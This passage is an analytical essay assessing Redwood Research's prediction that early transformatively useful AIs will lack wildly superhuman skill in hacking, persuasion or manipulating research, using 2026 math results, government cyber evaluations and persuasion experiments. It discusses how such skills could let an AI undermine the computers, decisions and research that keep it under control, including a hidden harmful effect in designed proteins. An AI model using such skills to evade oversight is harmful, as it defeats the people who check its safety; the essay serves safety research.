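- Hidden mechanism. The work looks ordinary, but it has an unexpected effect by means that a team couldn't follow. People don't know there is anything to look for until it is too late.
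- Unmatched feat. The AI does something that a team couldn't do, without making it obvious that it is putting a lot of thought into it. People may understand the result perfectly well once they see it.

A hidden mechanism seems the most worrying of these, because people who know they don't understand how something works can at least decide how much to rely on it.

All three are extremes. Redwood admits that an AI would already be considerably harder to manage if its work were merely "quite hard to understand". An AI that falls just short of the standard in every field could still be a serious problem.

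### Speed and numbers don't count

The description of an unmatched feat, taken literally, would include some feats that differ from human work only in quantity. Suppose an AI looks for a new battery material by examining ten million candidates, and a chemist would need ten minutes to assess each one. Assessing them all would take one chemist more than 800 years of full-time work, so no team could do it in months.

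Redwood excludes cases like this in a footnote, as long as people can properly understand each step. Its example is a tree search, in which a program explores possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, concentrating on the promising branches. The whole search may be far beyond any person, but if a team could judge well enough how good each position is and which moves to explore, the result is superhuman only because of the amount of searching. If an AI influenced how the process was put together, people have to understand that too. For example, if the AI chose the ten million materials from a trillion by a method nobody could follow, choosing them could have taken wildly superhuman skill.

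In his 2014 book, Bostrom similarly distinguished between superintelligence that is just faster, superintelligence made up of many minds, and superintelligence of a higher quality. A thousand fast uploads would belong to the first two kinds, so they could be very dangerous without having any wildly superhuman skill.

The distinction between quantitative and qualitative advantages is useful, but training can turn the first into something much more like the second. AlphaGo Zero learned partly by training its network to predict the results of its own searches. After enough training, the network could predict almost at once what had previously taken a long search to find. Each of those early searches might have been easy to follow, but nobody could read the reasons for a move from the finished network.

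### Move 37

Redwood's example of an unforeseen, wildly superhuman act is Move 37. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played it in March 2016 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and went on to win that game. The move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which was unconventional, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000.

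Move 37 probably doesn't meet Redwood's own standard. Professionals soon explained its point, so it wasn't an open mystery. It wasn't a hidden mechanism either, since everyone could see it was strange. A team of professionals with months to study the position might well have found the move, which would rule out an unmatched feat. Failing to predict a move in a live game is much less serious than failing to understand it after months of work.

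Quantity is also part of the explanation. The network that suggested moves to AlphaGo had been trained on human games and gave this move a very low probability, but the search picked it. However, the search relied on a second network to evaluate positions, and nobody could say exactly how that network produced its evaluations.

AlphaGo's play as a whole is a better candidate. But Lee won one of the five games with only two hours of main thinking time, so a team with a week for every move might have matched the 2016 version. Later Go programs are far stronger and would probably pass the test if the team couldn't use Go software.

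### Where such a skill would be dangerous

An unbeatable Go program poses little safety risk because it can only play Go. Language models are also wildly superhuman at predicting the next word of a text, as Redwood points out, and that ability is harmless in itself.

The three problematic domains Redwood lists are hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific results or conceptual arguments. These are presumably on the list because a company relies on computers to restrict its AI, on employees to make decisions about it, and on research to find out whether it is safe. An AI with wildly superhuman skill in any of these domains could undermine the computers, the decisions, or the research.

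Biology isn't on the list, although an engineered disease is one of the most commonly discussed routes to catastrophe. Elsewhere in the same post, Redwood does give a biological example. It imagines a company that needs its general-purpose AI to do some protein engineering and trains it on a great deal of data about protein structure. Someone asks for a safe, easily made protein that turns cancerous cells green, and the AI immediately gives an amino acid sequence, with no written reasoning or intermediate tests. Its proteins do well in early trials, but the company worries that something terrible will happen if large numbers of people use them.

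This is an open mystery, because the company knows that it doesn't understand how the AI designs proteins. It could also become a hidden mechanism, because the company can know that the AI is wildly superhuman at the task without knowing whether a particular protein has a second, harmful effect.

People already use drugs they don't fully understand. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, and trials and experience showed that they were safe enough. But trials are meant to find accidental harm, and they offer much less protection against a designer that understands biology far better than the people running the trial and wants them to miss something. Redwood would be less worried if this skill in biology belonged to a separate program, a successor to DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, that the general AI used the way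 a human scientist would. It would be just as hard to understand, but it would have no plans of its own.

So the list is incomplete, at least for companies that use AI in biology. Redwood may not have meant it to be exhaustive, since it refers to "core" domains and calls hacking and persuasion the most obvious ones. It also says the safety work it has in mind probably doesn't directly require superhuman skill in a dangerous area. A company could perhaps leave biology off its list if it used its AI only for that work, but not if it also sold drug designs.

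A general test might work better than a list of domains. A domain is problematic if people will act on the AI's work without being able to check it and bad work could do enormous harm. Protein design meets both conditions, and so does designing the computer chips that everything else will run on.

Each extra domain is another way for an AI to turn out dangerous. If an AI had a 5% chance of being wildly superhuman in each domain, and the chances were independent, it would have a 14% chance of being wildly superhuman in at least one of three domains and a 26% chance in at least one of six. The chances probably aren't independent, because skill in these domains tends to rise with general ability, so the actual increase would be smaller.

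### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In January 2024, Redwood knew of no language model that had picked up a wildly superhuman skill at any non-trivial task from its general training, though it wondered whether photorealistic images might be an exception. Mathematics now offers a much stronger candidate. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from a model it hadn't released. One proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

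Comparing the AI with a team that has months to work is a harder test than comparing it with the best individuals, but the strongest results may well pass it. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. Another answers a question about random algorithms that had occupied a whole subcommunity. If specialists have failed to solve a problem for decades, a team probably wouldn't have solved it in a few more months.

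The model didn't succeed very often, though. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups, or about 6% of the problems. With so many attempts, some successes were bound to be on problems that were easier than they looked. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), one user said that agents using publicly available models had already solved a few of them. A human team with those models as tools could have done the same. This explains away some of the results, but hardly the most famous ones.

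Running many copies doesn't seem to explain these results either. Nearly every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. That took about 88 hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Mathematicians were already closing in on that problem, so it is a weaker example of something people couldn't do. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland warns that claims about a single agent and a single prompt are unverified until outsiders can reproduce them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

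The results still don't meet Redwood's full definition of an unmatched feat, which requires that the effort not be obvious. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, or about 7 to 140 novels' worth of text. The model was also doing what OpenAI had asked.

#### Badly written or beyond understanding

The manuscripts might also remain mysterious to humans. Aaronson wrote the day after their release that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found a new recursive construction at the centre of the Unique Games proof and called it "alien craziness".

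But she also thought the paper was horribly written, because it left important things unclear and had irrelevant citations. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for two of the central claims, it pieced them together from all over the paper. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes another mathematician who found a paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the Navier–Stokes proof wasn't written for humans but could help the field after serious rewriting, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

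People may fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because they can't grasp its ideas. To find out which, someone has to write a good explanation and give specialists months to study it, and by late November less than two months had passed. There are already signs that specialists will understand at least some of the proofs. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like something experts in those methods could learn.

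It's also unclear what understanding a proof requires. Stan Letovsky, who studied how programmers understand code by analysing what they said while working, hopes that some of the lessons carry over to mathematics (Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*). A reader can follow every line of a proof without seeing why it works. That is a great loss for the advance of mathematics, but it matters less for safety, because the theorem is true if every step is valid. By contrast, someone who reads a protein's whole amino-acid sequence learns almost nothing about what the protein will do.

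#### With and without a formal check

About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. People can rely on these theorems without understanding the proofs, provided the formal statement means what they think it means. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. Confirming it should be easy for the Riemann result, whose formal statement is nine lines long.

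The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a formal check can also leave readers confused. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who read the paper to learn why the certified proof works could therefore have studied a different argument.

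A hidden mechanism could occur in the results without a Lean proof, as a flaw that no team could find. So far, people have found only ordinary errors, some within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that bad mathematicians also used to write badly, which warned readers to be careful, but AI writes convincingly whether it is right or wrong. This is a mild version of manipulating conceptual arguments. The ability would be wildly superhuman only if a team could spend months examining a false argument and still believe it. The proof checker Lean prevents this in mathematics when the formal statement is right, but nothing comparable exists for an argument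 about whether an AI is safe to release.

The best of the manuscripts therefore come close to an unmatched feat, but in a field that isn't obviously dangerous. Finding true proofs is a different skill from making false ones convincing. Mathematics could still lead to a problematic domain, because a fast method for breaking modern encryption would be both a mathematical discovery and a very powerful hacking tool.

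### A prediction about early AIs

Redwood's definition of transformatively useful AI doesn't mention wildly superhuman skills, so even an AI that could hack anything and persuade anyone might qualify.

Redwood predicts that early transformatively useful AIs will lack wildly superhuman skills in problematic domains, partly because it thinks much less capable AIs would already be very useful. Its argument that these AIs won't be uncontrollable depends on this prediction, which it thinks is probably right but calls one of its main uncertainties. An early transformatively useful AI that was wildly superhuman at persuasion would refute the prediction, but wildly superhuman skill at mathematics alone would not.

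The claim that transformatively useful AI will have no wildly superhuman skill in a problematic domain is a prediction about AI that can greatly reduce later risks. If the definition of "transformatively useful AI" also required the absence of such skills, the claim would be true by definition, and readers would learn nothing from it about what to expect. The open question would then be whether any AI will ever meet the definition, and whether it will arrive in time to help.

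Suppose a company builds Model A, which could do excellent safety research but is also wildly superhuman at persuasion. A year later, the company finishes Model B, which it trained differently and which is just as good at the research but no more persuasive than a talented lawyer. Model A is the first transformatively useful AI under Redwood's definition, so the prediction is false. Under the stricter definition, Model B is the first and the prediction is true, even though the company has already had Model A for a year.

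## Whether the first useful AIs would be wildly superhuman at hacking or persuasion

Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect that companies won't build something like Model A first:

- An AI that was wildly superhuman at everything would have been useful earlier, at a lower level of ability.
- The most useful work doesn't require anyone to train an AI to be wildly superhuman at hacking, persuasion, or manipulating scientific results and arguments.
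- An AI probably won't become wildly superhuman at one of these by accident, because skill at them tends to rise along with general ability.

### Useful at a lower level

Redwood thinks an AI about as capable as a top scientist would probably be very useful, because its developer could run a huge number of cheap, fast copies. The first useful AI could be wildly superhuman at everything only if every weaker AI before it had been of little use. That might happen if capability jumped sharply, but progress so far hasn't looked like that. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, and the models doing this still have obvious weaknesses.

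Redwood considers one possible exception, in which an AI is capable of wildly superhuman work but its developers can't get even human-level research out of it. By the time they could, the AI's abilities would far exceed the work they were getting from it. Redwood thinks this is unlikely, because developers could probably have got human-level work out of an earlier AI by training it on good examples of people doing the task and then rewarding it for good results.

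That reply is convincing for tasks like programming, where good examples are plentiful and results are easy to judge, but less so for the hardest safety research, where there are few examples and experts disagree about which are good.

### Training for it on purpose

If a company did train an AI to be wildly superhuman in a dangerous area, as in the protein example, Redwood thinks the company would probably at least know that it might have a problem.

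Security is the difficult case for the second premise, because Karnofsky's list includes finding and patching holes in software, and finding a hole is also the first step in hacking. An AI wouldn't have to be wildly superhuman to help. Thousands of copies of an AI that matched a good security researcher could check code that nobody has had time to read, which might do enormous good. But defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, so they will want better AIs as the attackers' AIs improve.

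Hacking skill is already in demand. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 article from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. So Redwood seems right that useful work doesn't require wildly superhuman hacking. But it is predicting which AIs companies will build, and companies may train for more hacking skill than safety work needs because customers will pay for it.

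### Picking it up by accident

Redwood illustrates the third premise with an extreme case. Suppose the only large collection of training text available were chat logs of people trying to extort and manipulate each other. An AI trained on these logs might become wildly superhuman at extortion before it was much use for anything else, even though its developers never wanted that.

Redwood gives several reasons to think real training is different. An AI that is good at one task in a domain tends to be good at the others, so developers have to worry about a few clusters of dangerous skills rather than hundreds of unrelated ones. Skill in these clusters also tends to rise with general ability, unless developers train much more heavily on them than on the work they want done. AlphaGo, for example, was trained only on Go and became superhuman at it without gaining general ability. Ordinary text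 probably isn't especially good at teaching dangerous skills. When developers train an AI by trial and error, they can probably find exercises that teach fewer dangerous skills but build general competence nearly as well.

The last reason is that the AIs of January 2024 had strengths and weaknesses not wildly different from people's, at least on broad tasks such as programming, writing essays and doing research. Redwood warned that this was based on only a few examples. This reason has held up less well than the others, because newer models such as Mythos 5.2 have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses.

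#### Two objections

Some people told Redwood that AIs would become much better than humans at persuasion before they were good at science, because their training includes a vast amount of human conversation. Redwood took this seriously, but replied that although training might give AIs an advantage in persuasion, evolution has probably done more to make people resist persuasion than to make them good at modern science. Redwood also thought the best AIs of the time weren't particularly good at persuasion compared with science.

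The other objection was that an AI that had read all the world's public code might immediately know about serious flaws in the software everyone uses. Redwood doubted that an AI with human-level programming ability would automatically notice these flaws while learning from the code. It also thought a company could probably afford to write new software and keep most of its AIs from reading it, though this would not protect against hardware flaws.

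#### Imitating human thought

Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 30% to 40% that early transformatively useful AIs will get a large part of their abilities from imitating human thinking, and a higher chance if those AIs arrive soon. An AI that learned to think by copying people would probably have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as they do. It could still surpass people, but it would be less likely to become wildly superhuman at hacking or persuasion before it was very useful.

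An AI that learns to predict human writing doesn't necessarily learn to think like a human. For example, it might learn to predict the answers in an arithmetic textbook by a method no person would use. Redwood makes this point itself, and it is one reason the estimate isn't higher.

The argument doesn't depend much on the estimated chance that an early AI mostly imitates human thinking. Suppose the chance of an early AI having a wildly superhuman skill in a problematic domain is 3% if it mostly imitates human thinking and 15% if it doesn't. With a 35% chance of imitation, the overall chance is about 11%. Lowering the chance of imitation to 10% raises the overall chance to about 14%. Most of the risk comes from the cases without imitation, where Redwood has to rely on its other arguments.

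The chance that the first useful AIs will learn their skills by imitating people has probably fallen since 2024, because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In this method, an AI tries many approaches and training reinforces whatever works, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

Redwood asked for counterarguments because this was one of its main uncertainties. The evidence on both hacking and persuasion is much better now than it was then.

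### Hacking

The AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over fully, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It had also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version couldn't, in three of ten.

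This is impressive but nowhere near wildly superhuman. Five people working for six months would put in about 5,000 hours, 250 times as long as the institute thinks one person needs. The network was also small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and the AI began with access to it.

These results also help answer the objection about reading code. The AI Security Institute says that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete hacking tasks meant for beginners, although they had presumably read an enormous amount of code. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Reading code wasn't enough to make an AI a good hacker. AIs became good at hacking later, as they also got much better at programming and long tasks, roughly as Redwood expected.

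#### Faster than the trend

The speed of improvement is more worrying than any one of these results. The AI Security Institute estimates the length of the hacking tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimated 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

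Nobody can say exactly how much better, because the test was too easy. Its six longest tasks would take an expert between eight and twelve hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute limits how much text an AI can use on each task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, AIs succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a task length for them. The human times are also uncertain, since experts have attempted only some of the tasks and the other times are estimates.

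#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

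In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also found and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones.

The "Critical" level isn't defined by comparison with people, so it can't be used to judge whether Astra is wildly superhuman. Human researchers also find unknown flaws in well-protected browsers, and some win prizes for it at annual contests, often after long preparation. An AI could reach OpenAI's threshold by doing the same work faster and against more systems, which Redwood doesn't count as wildly superhuman. OpenAI was also reporting the two unexpected flaws to the software's maintainers, which suggests it thought they could understand and fix them.

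#### A network with no planted way in

The most recent result is harder to judge. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

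GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never solved it. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error made the test easier than the institute intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, though they still had no login details. Nobody was defending the network, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them helping with attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But it also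 said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The five months is how long the institute took to build the network, not how long people would need to break into it. A proper comparison would give a skilled team the same starting point and several months to work. Such a team would probably succeed, since companies regularly hire people to break into their own well-protected networks, and those people often get in. Even if each hour of Astra's work was worth 30 hours of an expert's, the median run would equal only 450 expert hours, less than a tenth of what the team would have.

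So Astra's performance probably isn't wildly superhuman, but we can be less confident of this than with The Last Ones, because an AI that passes a test every time could be just good enough to pass or far better. According to The Jakarta Post, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says both Astra models did original security research of a kind it hadn't seen from AI before.

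Zero Energy also weakens Redwood's reply that writing new software would protect a company. New software would help against an AI that had memorised flaws in the old software, but much less against one that can find its way through a network it has never seen. A simulated company presumably still runs a lot of familiar software, though.

AI can still be a security risk before it becomes wildly superhuman. The Jakarta Post reports that separate attackers have recently used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

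### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, and published their analysis plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

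AI moved people by about 13 points on average, well ahead of every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

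Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

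#### Better, or just faster

AI therefore seems to be better than the best people at this kind of persuasion, so Redwood's 2024 remark that AIs weren't particularly good at it is out of date. But most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AIs wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

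This resembles Redwood's distinction between doing more and doing something people can't do. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and people and AIs that made more claims generally changed more minds. The experiments can't show exactly why, but they give no sign that AI can influence people in ways a skilled debater couldn't match at the same pace.

It is also evidence against the first objection Redwood considered. If reading billions of human conversations had given AIs a far deeper understanding of how to change minds, some of that should have shown even in short, slow messages. (These were general-purpose AIs, though. One that a company had trained specifically to persuade might do better.)

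By the second experiment, the debaters had known about the task for around six weeks, had done about 16 hours of paid preparation, and had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This preparation narrowed the AI's lead over them from 6.0 to 4.1 points. But each debater worked alone during the conversation and couldn't paste in text written beforehand.

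A team with months to prepare could write detailed answers to almost everything people were likely to say about ten policy proposals. If the team could paste these answers into the conversation, the AI's speed would be much less of an advantage. The team might well match the AI, so the AI's lead doesn't meet Redwood's standard.

#### How long it lasts

Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

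This fits Redwood's idea that people are fairly resistant to persuasion, although forgetting could also explain it. It is less reassuring if the AI only needs someone to make one decision, such as approving a release, because changing their mind for an afternoon may be enough. An AI can also talk to the same person every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would build up.

The experiments have other limits that could make AI look stronger or weaker than it is. The participants were strangers who had signed up for online studies and communicated only in writing. A trusted colleague talking face to face might do better than any of these persuaders. On the other hand, the last experiment ended in May 2026, and its newest models were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, well before Astra.

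#### False claims

These conversations also provide a little evidence about Redwood's third domain, manipulating scientific results and arguments. People were very bad at telling when a persuader gave them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

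However, these were ordinary people with a few minutes to read each message, and Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with an automated web search. A team with months could check them far more thoroughly. An argument whose facts are all correct but whose conclusion doesn't follow is a harder case, because fact-checking wouldn't catch the error.

### Whether hacking has run ahead of research

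Neither skill seems to be wildly superhuman yet, but Redwood's third premise could be wrong if either is improving faster than the abilities that make AI useful. In May, the evidence on hacking seemed to support the premise. The AI Security Institute compared its figures with METR's and found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, slightly faster than the 4.7 months for hacking tasks.

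That comparison is weak because writing software is much more like hacking than like safety research. We would expect coding and hacking to improve together even if research judgement was hardly improving. We also can't tell from similar growth rates which skill was ahead to begin with. The 4.7-month figure excludes the two models that did much better than the trend.

By December, AI seemed to be further ahead in hacking than in speeding up research. Astra could break into a network that specialists had spent five months building and securing. METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of less than two, compared with the thirtyfold speed-up of research that Redwood imagined.

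But comparing a skill with an effect is misleading. Research can be slow even when the AI is very good, because people have to review the work or wait for computers. Astra faced no such delays in the simulated network. AI looks stronger at research if we compare skills with skills. In the same few months, an OpenAI model proved famous conjectures, and Chen and colleagues' automated researchers beat the first ideas of experienced safety researchers on every problem where both competed.

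Success is easy to check in hacking, mathematics and those safety problems. Developers can see whether an attack worked, a computer can check a proof, and Chen and colleagues had tests for each kind of bad behaviour. Developers can therefore let an AI practise such tasks millions of times and reinforce whatever succeeds. This works much less well for training an AI to judge which research question matters or whether an argument about a future AI is sound.

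Redwood expected dangerous skills to keep pace with general ability unless training concentrated on them. But training that concentrates on whatever is easy to check could push hacking ahead of the hardest safety research, even if no one gives hacking special attention. This seems the best reason to doubt the third premise. Persuasion is probably between the two in how easy it is to check, since a developer can measure whether people changed their minds but needs people to test it on.

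An AI that is very good at finding software flaws might improve security enough to count as transformatively useful, in which case hacking ability and transformative usefulness would arrive together. But security would improve that much only if people installed the fixes quickly, and many organisations take weeks.

#### Which comes first

Redwood's prediction can hold even if hacking is ahead of research, and fails only if an AI is already wildly superhuman at hacking when AI first becomes transformatively useful. To estimate the timing roughly, suppose that in May 2026 the best AIs could do hacking tasks that would take one expert 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the AI Security Institute's test. That length would have to double between eight and nine times to reach 5,000 hours, or six months' work for a team of five. This would happen in late 2029 if each doubling took 4.7 months,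 or around October 2027 if each took two months.

Even then, an AI wouldn't quite meet Redwood's standard, because a team could still do the same job in six months. But it would be close enough to worry about. In Todd's extrapolation, Claude does almost all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. If that made AI transformatively useful, it would do so about two years before AI hacking reached this level on the slower trend, or slightly after on the faster one.

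Both extrapolations go far beyond anything people have tested, and nobody has measured a doubling time as short as two months. But the slower trend is probably too slow, since the newest models have already exceeded it, and the institute said in December that it saw no evidence the acceleration would slow.
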